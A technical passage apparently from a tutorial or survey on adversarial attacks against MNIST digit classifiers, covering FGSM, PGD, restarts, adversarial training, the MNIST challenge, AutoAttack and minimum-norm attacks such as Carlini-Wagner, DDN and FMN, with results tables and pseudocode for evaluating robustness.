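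### Results from the PyTorch tutorial

The tutorial runs this attack on all 10,000 test images. Inkawhich's February 2026 version of the page and the July 2026 version show different results, although the code is the same. The table shows the accuracy at each budget and, in brackets, the drop from the row above in percentage points.

| ε | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.12% | 98.73% |
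| 0.05 | 96.05% (3.07) | 96.30% (2.43) |
| 0.10 | 87.43% (8.62) | 90.59% (5.71) |
| 0.15 | 71.08% (16.35) | 77.93% (12.66) |
| 0.20 | 48.59% (22.49) | 55.79% (22.14) |
| 0.25 | 27.18% (21.41) | 32.54% (23.25) |
| 0.30 | 14.11% (13.07) | 16.54% (16.00) |

The weights almost certainly changed between the two versions, since the later network misclassifies 39 more clean images. Anyone repeating the tutorial can tell from the clean accuracy which column to compare with. The July network is slightly worse on clean images but better at every budget above zero, by as much as 7.2 points at ε = 0.20. Two networks with the same architecture can differ by that much, so a gap of a few points between separately trained networks is weak evidence that a defence works.

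As ε grows, accuracy falls slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again, because images have different thresholds. An image's threshold is the smallest ε at which the step makes the network misclassify it. If the logit margin fell linearly with ε, the threshold would be the margin divided by the sum of the absolute derivatives of that margin. A well-trained network has a large margin on most images, so few thresholds lie below 0.05. Most lie between 0.10 and 0.25, where the curve is steepest. Beyond that, the curve flattens because few correctly classified images are left. The network misclassifies half the test images at an ε of about 0.20 in the February results and about 0.21 in the July results.

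The tutorial's commentary doesn't match either column. It places the drop to random guessing (10% accuracy) between 0.25 and 0.30, but both networks are still above 14% at 0.30. An attack can also push accuracy far below the 10% expected from guessing.

### The 2014 results and the linearity explanation

The original experiments used ε = 0.25 on pixels between 0 and 1. Goodfellow and colleagues justified such a large budget by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly binary, either ink or no ink, and that people could still read the altered digits. Their results included:

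| Classifier | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier with no hidden layer | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks combined | 91.1% | not reported |
| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% on its errors |
| Maxout network trained partly on FGSM images | 17.9% | 81.4% on its errors |

A maxout network is built from units that each output the largest of several weighted sums. An RBF network responds strongly only to images close to patterns it has stored, which explains why its confidence was very low when it was wrong. Combining twelve networks gave almost no protection when the attack used the gradient of the whole group. Training on FGSM images helped far more, but the 17.9% error rate was measured against a single gradient step. Later work has shown that networks trained this way can fail badly against repeated steps.

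One further experiment used logistic regression, which turns a single weighted sum into a probability, to tell 3s from 7s. FGSM raised the model's error from 1.6% to 99%. No other L∞ attack with the same budget could raise the loss more on this model. The loss is a curved function of the score, but it always rises as the score for the correct digit falls, so the change that lowers the score most also raises the loss most, however large ε is. Apart from clipping, the attack adds the same pattern to every 3 and the reverse pattern to every 7.

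With ten digits, this guarantee fails even for a single layer, because the gradient mixes the weights of nine wrong digits and one pattern of pixel changes can't match all of them. An exact attack is still easy. For each wrong digit in turn, the attacker takes a sign step using the difference between that digit's weights and the correct digit's, clips the result and checks whether the network misreads it. If all nine attempts fail, no adversarial input exists within the budget.

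Goodfellow and colleagues used these results to argue that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear rather than too irregular. If a linear model has mean absolute weight m and the image has n pixels, the score shifts by εmn, so a tiny change per pixel can have a large effect when n is large. Common deep networks are nonlinear but behave almost linearly over short distances. When they varied ε for an image of a 4, the logits of a maxout network followed a few straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε.

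Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score of the unaltered image also grows with n, so the perturbation's relative effect stays the same. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Making the classifier misread 99% of the test digits took an L2 change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Dividing by the image's width gives 0.16 and 0.155 per pixel, so the extra pixels made little difference. They also built two classes of image that a linear classifier separates perfectly and for which no adversarial inputs exist, because any change large enough to alter the answer also turns the image into a real member of the other class. In their view, vulnerability arises when the boundary between two classes is tilted so that it passes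 close to the real images.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, kept the argument from gradients but corrected how fast the shift grows with the number of pixels, n. Typical starting weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the shift grows with √n instead of n. With weights of size 1/28 on a 784-pixel image, ε = 0.1 shifts the score by 2.8. Doubling the width and height gives 3,136 pixels and weights of 1/56, and the shift doubles to 5.6 instead of quadrupling. They proved this growth for untrained networks and also observed it in trained ones, though strong regularisation (a penalty on large gradients) reduced it.

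Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits are a good reason to doubt that the number of pixels alone explains why adversarial inputs exist. This doubt doesn't make FGSM any less effective at finding them.

### Where one step breaks down

The straight-line approximation can be badly wrong about the size of the loss without harming the attack. One example is the 7 whose margin fell from 6.9 to −0.9. If we consider only the digits 7 and 1 for simplicity, its loss is ln(1 + e^−m), where m is the margin. At m = 6.9, the loss and its slope are both about 0.001 in size, so the approximation predicts a loss of about 0.009 after the margin falls by 7.8. The actual loss is ln(1 + e^0.9) = 1.24, about 140 times as large. The attack still works because it uses only the signs of the derivatives. The logit margin is usually closer to a straight line than the loss, so it is the better quantity to plot against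 ε.

The attack works less well when the gradient's signs change on the way from x to x′. ReLUs often cause this, because a hidden unit that outputs zero for the original image contributes nothing to the gradient but may switch on during the step. Suppose the margin starts at 2 and falls by 30 for each unit of ε until a hidden unit switches on at ε = 0.1, after which the margin rises by 30 per unit. At ε = 0.1 the margin is −1 and the attack succeeds. At ε = 0.15 the margin is back to 0.5 and the attack fails, even though the successful image at 0.1 is within the larger budget. Trying several smaller step sizes in the same direction can find such an image, and each takes one forward pass. This doesn't help if the best direction has changed. The attacker then has to recompute the gradient along the way, as PGD does.

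A second gradient, computed at x′, shows how well the approximation held. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) measures the cosine of the angle between the gradients before and after the step. A value near 1 means the gradient kept its direction. A value near 0 means the two gradients are nearly perpendicular, so the first no longer describes how the loss changes near x′. *SORA* uses this measure during training, but it works equally well for checking a finished attack. A simpler warning sign is a loss that is lower after the step than before it.

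The worst failures occur in networks trained on FGSM images. Teymourian and colleagues tested one trained with a fixed budget of 8/255. Its accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply at ε = 2/255 but was high again at 6/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, since a larger budget includes every image a smaller one allows. In such networks, accuracy under FGSM can exceed clean accuracy while accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero. Mehouachi and Jabari saw a similar collapse on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, after training with the sign step at 8/255, but not after training with an L2 step at 32/255. In their 2018 lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues strongly discourage using FGSM to judge a defence, because a single gradient often gives too little information about the surrounding region.

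## Repeating the step within a fixed limit

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces FGSM's one large step with many small ones. It computes a new gradient after each step, so it can change direction, and it moves the image back into the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the usual test of robustness. The method is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss, which raises the loss itself.

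### The algorithm

For an image x with correct digit y, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which replaces an image outside the allowed region with the nearest one inside it. Under an L∞ limit each pixel has its own interval, from max(0, xⱼ − ε) to min(1, xⱼ + ε), so the projection only has to clip each pixel to its interval. The full attack is:

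```
1  for each restart:
2      x_adv = clip(x + random values between −ε and ε, 0, 1)
3      repeat for the chosen number of steps:
4          g = gradient of the loss at x_adv, for the correct digit y
5          x_adv = x_adv + α * sign(g)
6          x_adv = clip(x_adv, x − ε, x + ε)
7          x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 1)
8          if the network misreads x_adv: return it
9  return the image with the highest loss found in any restart
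```

The limits in line 6 come from the original image x. If the code used the previous step's image instead, 40 steps of 0.01 could move a pixel by 0.4 whatever the budget. Line 8 checks every image along the way because a later step can undo a success. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) reports that many implementations return only the last image.

The random start in line 2 gives each restart a different path. On MNIST, it leaves about half the black background pixels unchanged, because clipping returns them to 0.

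The table shows the steps for one pixel with an original brightness of 0.20, a budget of 0.30 and a step size of 0.15. The pixel's brightness must stay between 0 and 0.50, and the random start adds 0.12.

| Step | Sign of derivative | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1 | + | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | + | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 3 | − | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 4 | − | 0.20 | 0.20 |
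| 5 | − | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 6 | − | −0.10 | 0.00 |

The budget stops the pixel at 0.50 in step 2, and the valid brightness range stops it at 0 in step 6. The derivative changes sign after step 2 because the other 783 pixels have changed too, so brightening this one no longer raises the loss. If the derivative was also positive at the original image, FGSM would have left the pixel at 0.50.

### The L2 version

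Under an L2 limit, the step is α·g / ‖g‖₂, which is the gradient g itself scaled to a fixed length α. Mądry and colleagues fixed the length to make α easier to choose. If the perturbation δ is then longer than the limit ε, the projection multiplies all of it by ε / ‖δ‖₂. With a limit of 2 and a perturbation of length 2.5, the factor is 0.8, so a pixel change of 0.5 becomes 0.4.

The order of rescaling and clipping can change the result. Take an image with one black pixel and one at 0.5, a limit of 0.4, and a perturbation of (−0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. Rescaling first gives (−0.24, 0.32). Clipping then cancels the change to the black pixel and leaves (0, 0.32), whose length is a fifth below the limit. Clipping first gives (0, 0.4), which is already within the limit. Both results are valid, but the second is the true projection here.

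### Choosing the step size and the number of steps

A random start can put a pixel at one end of its interval when the most damaging value is at the other end, up to 2ε away. In T steps a pixel travels at most αT, so the settings should satisfy

αT ≥ 2ε

The steps need to add up to at least 2ε, the width of a pixel's allowed interval, and a pixel whose derivative changes sign on the way has to travel further. When Mądry and colleagues tested a range of budgets, they used 100 steps of 2.5ε/100, for a total of 2.5ε. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses 40 steps of 2ε/40, for a total of exactly 2ε. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, took 20 steps of 0.25ε, for a total of 5ε. The best-known MNIST setting, from Mądry and colleagues' main attack, falls short of the minimum. It takes 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3, so a pixel can travel only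 0.40, while crossing its interval may take 0.60.

Steps can also be too large. With α = 2ε, every step puts each pixel with a nonzero derivative at one end of its interval, so the search skips the values in between. A step size of a tenth to a quarter of ε is a reasonable start, with enough steps to satisfy the rule.

More steps help only until the loss levels off. In Durgule's runs, it levelled off before the twentieth step. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports that with a fixed step size the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, and warns against judging an attack's strength by its step count. An easy way to test whether an attack has enough steps is to double them and see whether accuracy falls.

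### Results on an ordinary digit network

Hummel and colleagues ran FGSM and PGD on the same MNIST network at the same budgets. The network is similar to Inkawhich's, and they trained it only on unaltered images. Their PGD took 20 steps of 0.01 from one random start. The last column shows how far a pixel may have to move to cross its interval.

| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Difference in points | 2ε |
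|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.63% | 98.63% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 1.13 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 9.48 | 0.20 |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 27.73 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% | 21.87 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 1.31 | 0.60 |

At ε = 0.02, FGSM and PGD are almost equally strong, presumably because the gradient hardly changes over such a short distance. At 0.15, PGD makes the network misclassify 2,773 more images than FGSM does. At 0.30, both attacks leave few images correctly classified.

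The step-size rule shows a weakness in these settings. Twenty steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.20, so it can cross its whole interval only if the budget is 0.10 or less. At ε = 0.30, a mid-grey pixel can reach a given end of its interval only if the random start puts it within 0.20 of that end, which happens a third of the time. Half of the black pixels start at 0 and can't get brighter than 0.20, although the budget allows 0.30 and FGSM uses all of it.

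PGD still lowered accuracy more than FGSM at every budget, so the main result holds. But at ε = 0.15 and above, longer steps would probably have lowered accuracy further. With 20 steps, a total travel of 2.5ε requires a step size of about 0.019 at ε = 0.15 and 0.0375 at ε = 0.30.

### What restarts add

Hummel and colleagues repeated the attack at ε = 0.15 from five random starts. Accuracy ranged from 32.36% to 32.54%, with a standard deviation of 0.07 points, or 7 images. This spread was far smaller than the effect of a simple defence they tested, which reduced the number of grey levels. The small spread shows only that each run fools about the same number of images. The runs may fool different ones, so a single run may not be enough.

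Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 images are borderline, and each run succeeds on each of them with probability 0.5. The number of successes then varies between runs with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7, the same as the spread above. One run succeeds on about 100 of the 200. At least one of five runs succeeds on about 194, because all five fail on an image with probability 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03. Counting an image as robust only if every run fails on it would therefore lower the measured accuracy by 0.94 points compared with a single run, even though the five runs give almost identical results.

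The correct way to combine restarts is to count an image as successfully attacked if any run succeeds on it. Averaging the runs' accuracies, or reporting the lowest, discards most of what the extra runs found. Restarts matter most for images that are hard to attack. If one run succeeds on an image 5% of the time, at least one of fifty independent runs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92.

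Restarts also take a lot of computation. Fifty restarts of 100 steps require 5,000 gradients per image, compared with one for FGSM. Skipping images on which an earlier run has already fooled the network avoids most of this computation for an ordinary network, but much less for one that resists attack.

### Training a network to resist

Adversarial training makes a network more robust by training it on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as

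minimise over θ the average of [max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

Adversarial training runs the attack inside an ordinary training loop. For each batch, the code runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. For MNIST, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used 40 steps of size 0.01 at ε = 0.3, from a random start. It didn't use restarts, because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up in training.

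Training on FGSM images gives no protection against PGD on MNIST. One network trained this way correctly classified 92.9% of the clean test images and 99.9% of those altered by FGSM, but 0.0% of those altered by PGD. Network size also matters. Small networks trained on PGD images ended up predicting the same digit for every image, although ordinary training had worked for them.

Their main network had convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and a hidden layer of 1,024 units. After ordinary training it reached 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3. After adversarial training it reached 98.8% and 95.6%. PGD lowered the second figure further, by an amount that depended on the effort:

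| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Durgule found that this kind of robustness depends heavily on the perturbation budget ε used in training. The experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST, and scored each image by the worst of three restarts. A network trained with ε = 0.1 kept 72.98% accuracy at that budget but 8.35% at 0.2, while one trained with ε = 0.2 kept 68.24% at 0.2. A network without adversarial training misclassified all 10,000 images at both budgets.

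### The MNIST challenge

The same group, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), invited other researchers to attack another network trained in this way. They kept its weights secret at first, released them in October 2017, and from November ranked white-box attacks at ε = 0.3 in pixel units. They stopped accepting entries in May 2022. The ranking includes:

| Attack | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
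| FGSM | November 2017 | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | August 2018 | 88.79% |
| Interval Attacks | February 2019 | 88.42% |
| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

Someone who stopped after a single 100-step run would count 9,252 images as robust. At least 452 of those have adversarial inputs within the budget, because the best attack leaves only 8,800 images correctly classified. Restarts alone account for 290 of them, and new methods took almost four years to find the other 162.

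In the original work, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would find much higher losses. The ranking is broadly consistent with this conjecture for PGD with many restarts, but not for a single run. Losses can be close together and still fall on both sides of the point where the network's answer changes. When only two digits have non-negligible probability, the answer changes at a loss of 0.69, so a run ending at 0.66 fails and one ending at 0.72 succeeds.

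### How the challenge network resists

The network's resistance comes partly from thresholding pixel values in its first layer. Mądry and colleagues inspected that layer and found that it used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. Such a filter computes ReLU(ax − b) for each pixel value x, so its output is zero until the pixel is bright enough. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for instance, brightening a black pixel to 0.3 doesn't change the output. The derivative is also zero, so the gradient doesn't show that a larger change would matter.

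Thresholds like these are suited to defending against an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3. Mądry and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply just above that limit and suspected that training had tuned the thresholds to it. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model* describes attempts to retrain the network for limits up to 1.0, and the results suggest that training fails above 0.3. No training could succeed at 0.5 or more, because an attacker could then turn every image the same uniform grey.

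The network is much less robust under other norms. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) compares it with several others and attributes its apparent lead under L∞ to the choice of 0.3 as the cut-off. Under an L0 limit of 12 pixels, it was less robust than all the others, including an ordinary convolutional network, probably because an L0 attacker can turn a black pixel fully white, which takes it past any useful threshold. Under L2, PGD failed even with a budget of 4.5, but an attack that uses no gradients showed that the network was much weaker than this suggested.

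However, the thresholds don't explain all of the robustness. Mądry and colleagues built the features they had found into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

### Choosing the step size automatically

Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) removes the need to choose α. The user sets only the number of steps. The search starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole region, and halves it when progress slows. For a run of 100 steps it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and halves the step size if either of these is true:

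- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. At the first check, this means 16 or fewer out of 22.
- The step size stayed the same at the last check, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

After each halving of the step size, the search continues from the best image found so far. At ε = 0.3, the step size starts at 0.6 and can fall to 0.6 / 2⁸ ≈ 0.0023. The large early steps cover more of the region, and the small late ones refine the best result. The checks become more frequent towards the end because smaller steps make smaller gains.

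APGD also uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous movement. If z is the image that an ordinary PGD step would produce, the next image is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + 0.75(z − xₜ) + 0.25(xₜ − xₜ₋₁))

Croce and Hein compared the methods on the challenge network, with 100 steps and five restarts each:

| Step size | PGD | PGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| ε/10 | 90.75% | 90.37% |
| ε/4 | 90.88% | 90.29% |
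| 2ε | 91.97% | 91.03% |
| Automatic (APGD) | | 89.40% |

In the challenge ranking, APGD with five restarts did slightly better than ordinary PGD with fifty. Across 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks, APGD beat the best of the six fixed settings on 32. On most of the other 11, the extreme step size of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein think these networks' defences make the gradient unhelpful, so large, almost random jumps find more adversarial inputs than smaller steps do.

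### AutoAttack

Even a well-tuned PGD attack can fail if its loss function or its use of gradients doesn't suit the network. Croce and Hein therefore combined four different attacks into a set called AutoAttack:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, with one run.
- APGD on a rescaled version of the logit margin, aimed at each of the nine wrong digits in turn.
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the nearest misread image, also aimed at each wrong digit.
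- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's outputs, with up to 5,000 tries.

The three gradient attacks take 100 steps per run. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The user has no settings to tune.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally published for 48 of 49 networks whose answers involve no randomness. The result for the remaining network differed by only 0.03 percentage points. For 13 networks, the drop was more than 10 points. One MNIST network had a published robust accuracy of 64.25% at ε = 0.3. APGD lowered this to 30.50% with the cross-entropy loss and to zero with the rescaled margin.

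On the challenge network, the two versions of APGD each left 90.57% of images correctly classified and FAB left 93.69%. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, left 88.56%, and the four together left 88.50%. The gradient attacks therefore succeeded on only six images where Square Attack had failed. Square Attack was the strongest of the four, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks in the study. Tests of a digit network trained to resist attack should therefore include it, even if the main interest is gradient search.

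AutoAttack is still the standard test in RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Some researchers shorten it to save computation, which makes networks look slightly more robust. For example, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out the FAB attack, cuts the steps from 100 to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images, and its accuracies are about 0.5% higher than those in RobustBench.

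Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that AutoAttack tests a single budget and doesn't show how close it came to the worst case. They built sets of minimum-norm attacks and tested them on 13 colour-photograph networks that they had not used to choose the attacks. They scored each set by how closely its curve of accuracy against budget matched the best result from all their attacks combined. With up to 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, the new sets matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 networks under L∞ and on 12 under L2. The L∞ scores differed by less than one point out of 100 on every network, so AutoAttack was already close to the best known result there. Changing the budget made more difference, moving all ten networks on the larger of their two photograph datasets by at least two places in AutoAttack's L∞ ranking.

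## Finding the smallest change or a chosen wrong digit

A fixed-budget attack such as PGD tests one ε at a time. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image. The distances for a set of test images give the accuracy under attack at every ε, so there is no need to choose one in advance.

### From distances to an accuracy curve

Suppose an attack on five images finds L2 distances of 0, 0.9, 1.3, 1.4 and 2.2, where 0 means the network misread the unaltered image. Accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images with a distance above ε, so it is 80% at ε = 0, 60% at 1 and 20% at 1.5. The median distance, 1.3, is the budget at which accuracy drops below half. The mean distance, 1.16, equals the area under the accuracy curve. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues score attacks by a version of this area, because an attack can look strong at one budget and weak at another.

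In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), Rony, Hafemann and colleagues ran three attacks on MNIST networks and kept the shortest distance found for each image. An ordinary network classified 40.8% of the images correctly at an L2 budget of 1.5 and 9.2% at 2.0. The best single attack left 42.1% correct at 1.5, so combining the attacks helped a little.

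A fixed-budget attack is still the better choice when only one budget matters, because it uses all its computation to search within that budget. It also tends to produce images that the network misclassifies by a wide margin. Images from a minimum-norm attack lie just past the point where the network's prediction changes, so rounding the pixels to 256 grey levels can change the prediction back.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

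Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced the best-known minimum-norm attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. As in the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues, a penalty replaces the strict requirement that the network misread the image:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ)

The first term keeps the change small. The second term penalises images that the network doesn't yet read as the target digit t, and c sets the weight of that penalty. For logits z, the penalty is

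f = max(highest logit among the other digits − z_t, −κ)

The earlier 7 had a logit of 10.0 for "7" and 3.1 for "1", so f starts at 6.9 if the target is 1. After the attack, the logits were 6.0 and 6.9. With κ = 0, the penalty has therefore reached its minimum of 0, and only the distance term can be reduced further. With κ = 5, the penalty is −0.9 and keeps falling until "1" leads by 5. A larger κ therefore gives a more confident error but requires a larger change. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 to measure distances.

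For an untargeted attack, f is the logit margin or −κ, whichever is larger. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes a library of attacks, shifts the penalty so that it reaches 0 when the wrong digit leads by κ. The shift only adds a constant, so it doesn't change the best image.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f, and the best gave distortions about a third the size of those from the worst. Cross-entropy did badly because its slope changes so much during the search. With only two possible digits, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit margin is about 0.001 at a margin of 6.9 and 0.5 at a margin of 0, so a value of c large enough to start the search is 500 times too large near the end. If f is the logit margin itself, that slope is always 1, and one value of c can work throughout.

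The full attack on one image looks like this:

```
1  c = 0.01
2  w = artanh(2x − 1), with x moved slightly inside the range 0 to 1
3  repeat up to 10,000 times:
4      x_adv = (tanh(w) + 1) / 2
5      loss = sum((x_adv − x)²) + c * f(x_adv)
6      update w to lower the loss
7      if the network reads x_adv as t and it is the nearest so far: keep it
8  raise c if this round never succeeded, lower it if it did; go to line 2
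9  after nine values of c: return the nearest image kept
```

Lines 2 and 4 keep the pixels valid. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, x_adv stays between 0 and 1 however the search changes w. Pure black corresponds to w = −∞, so line 2 has to move x slightly.

This matters on MNIST because most pixels are black. If the code represents black as 0.000001, w starts at −6.9 for a black pixel and must rise to −1.1 to reach a brightness of 0.1. Carlini and Wagner used the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step for each variable according to its recent gradients. With a learning rate of 0.01, Adam moves w by roughly 0.01 per step, so this change takes about 580 steps. A run of 100 steps would hardly change the background unless the learning rate were much higher.

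Clipping the pixels after each step, as PGD does, worked about as well. With the best f, the average distortions from the two methods differed by less than 3%.

### Searching for c

A simplified example shows why the attack has to search for c. Suppose the margin starts at 6.9 and falls by 4.6 for each unit of L2 distance r, so the network's answer changes at r = 1.5. Before that point the attack minimises r² + c(6.9 − 4.6r), which is lowest at r = 2.3c:

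| c | Distance moved | Remaining margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 5.84 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.61 |
| 0.652 or more | 1.5 | 0 |

If c is too small, the search settles on an image that the network still classifies correctly. A large c does no harm in this example, but in a real network it makes the first steps follow the direction in which f falls fastest, with little weight on distance. The search can then end at a misclassified image that is farther from the original than necessary.

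A common search multiplies c by ten until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly halves the interval between the largest c that failed and the smallest that succeeded. Here it would try 0.01, 0.1, 1, 0.55, 0.775 and so on. Nine values would narrow the threshold to between 0.648 and 0.663. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of the best distance for any c on 70% of images, and within 30% on 98%.

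A single c for the whole dataset would work badly. When Rony and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST, the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained networks often needed higher values.

### The 2016 distances

Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images, using a network with 99.5% clean accuracy. They ran the attack towards all nine wrong digits for each image and recorded the average distance to the easiest target, a random target and the hardest target:

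| Norm | Easiest digit | Random digit | Hardest digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| L∞ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| L0 (pixels) | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |

This attack succeeded every time. DeepFool, an earlier method, treats the network as linear, steps to the nearest estimated boundary and repeats. It needed an average L2 distance of 2.11 to produce any wrong digit. Later work has hardly improved on this attack's L2 distances for ordinary networks. On a similar network, Rony and colleagues measured a mean of 1.396 with this attack and 1.378 with the best of three attacks.

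The L∞ and L0 norms needed different procedures from L2. The L∞ norm depends only on the most-changed pixel, so gradient descent on it reduces only that pixel's change, and the search swings between pixels. Carlini and Wagner penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold by 10% after each success. For L0, they ran the L2 attack, reset the pixel that contributed least to the result and kept it at its original value, then repeated this until the attack failed.

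### Cheaper searches

Because it searches over c, the attack needs many gradient computations, an average of 54,007 per image in Rony and colleagues' tests. Their own method, DDN (decoupled direction and norm), uses a radius ε instead of c. It takes a gradient step of set length on the cross-entropy loss, then rescales the whole perturbation to length ε and clips the pixels. If the network misclassifies the current image, the next radius is 5% smaller. Otherwise it is 5% larger.

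Suppose the network's answer changes at a distance of 1.45 in the current direction. The radius starts at 1 and first exceeds this distance after eight 5% increases, at 1.477. It then falls to 1.404, rises to 1.474, falls to 1.400 and rises to 1.470. Each down-and-up pair multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the successful images slowly approach the boundary while the gradient steps search for a better direction.

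Rony and colleagues compared the untargeted attacks on 1,000 MNIST images:

| Attack | Gradients per image | Success | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, full search | 54,007 | 100% | 1.396 |
| Carlini and Wagner, 100 steps, one c | 100 | 99.4% | 1.592 |
| DeepFool | 98 | 75.4% | 1.969 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 100% | 1.456 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 100% | 1.424 |

With 100 steps, DDN's distances were 4% longer than those from the full search, but the batch took 1.5 seconds instead of 857. The means cover only successful attacks, so DeepFool's mean excludes the quarter of images on which it failed. The distances for those images have to be counted as infinite in a median or an accuracy curve.

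Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to other norms. Their attack, FMN, uses the logit margin instead of cross-entropy. Until it finds a misread image, it estimates the remaining distance by dividing the margin by the size of the margin's gradient. With a margin of 6.9 and a gradient of length 4.6, the estimate is 1.5. For L∞, the size is the sum of the absolute derivatives, as in the threshold formula for FGSM. After the first success, FMN shrinks or grows the radius by a percentage that decreases during the run. Unlike DDN, it leaves perturbations shorter than the radius unchanged.

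On an ordinary MNIST network, the median distances were 7 pixels in L0, 1.41 in L2 and 0.134 in L∞. FMN came within 10% of its final L2 distance after 16 queries to the network, compared with 110 for the Carlini and Wagner attack. The median distances are based on the best of several settings for each image. With one setting for all images, the L2 median rose to 1.61, and DDN did better at 1.47. A later version, *HO-FMN* (2024), also tunes the loss, the optimiser and the step-size schedule.

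The choice of attack matters much more for a network trained to resist adversarial inputs. On Mądry and colleagues' challenge network, the median L2 distance was 4.22 with the Carlini and Wagner attack (limited to 250 steps for each c), 1.71 with DDN and 1.23 with FMN. Someone who used only the Carlini and Wagner attack would conclude that adversarial training had roughly tripled the L2 distance. With FMN, the network was slightly easier to fool in L2 than the ordinary one, whose median distance was 1.41.

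### Changing as few pixels as possible

The L0 norm is awkward for gradient search because it counts a change of 0.001 the same as a change of 1. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count with a smooth approximation:

Σⱼ δⱼ² / (δⱼ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

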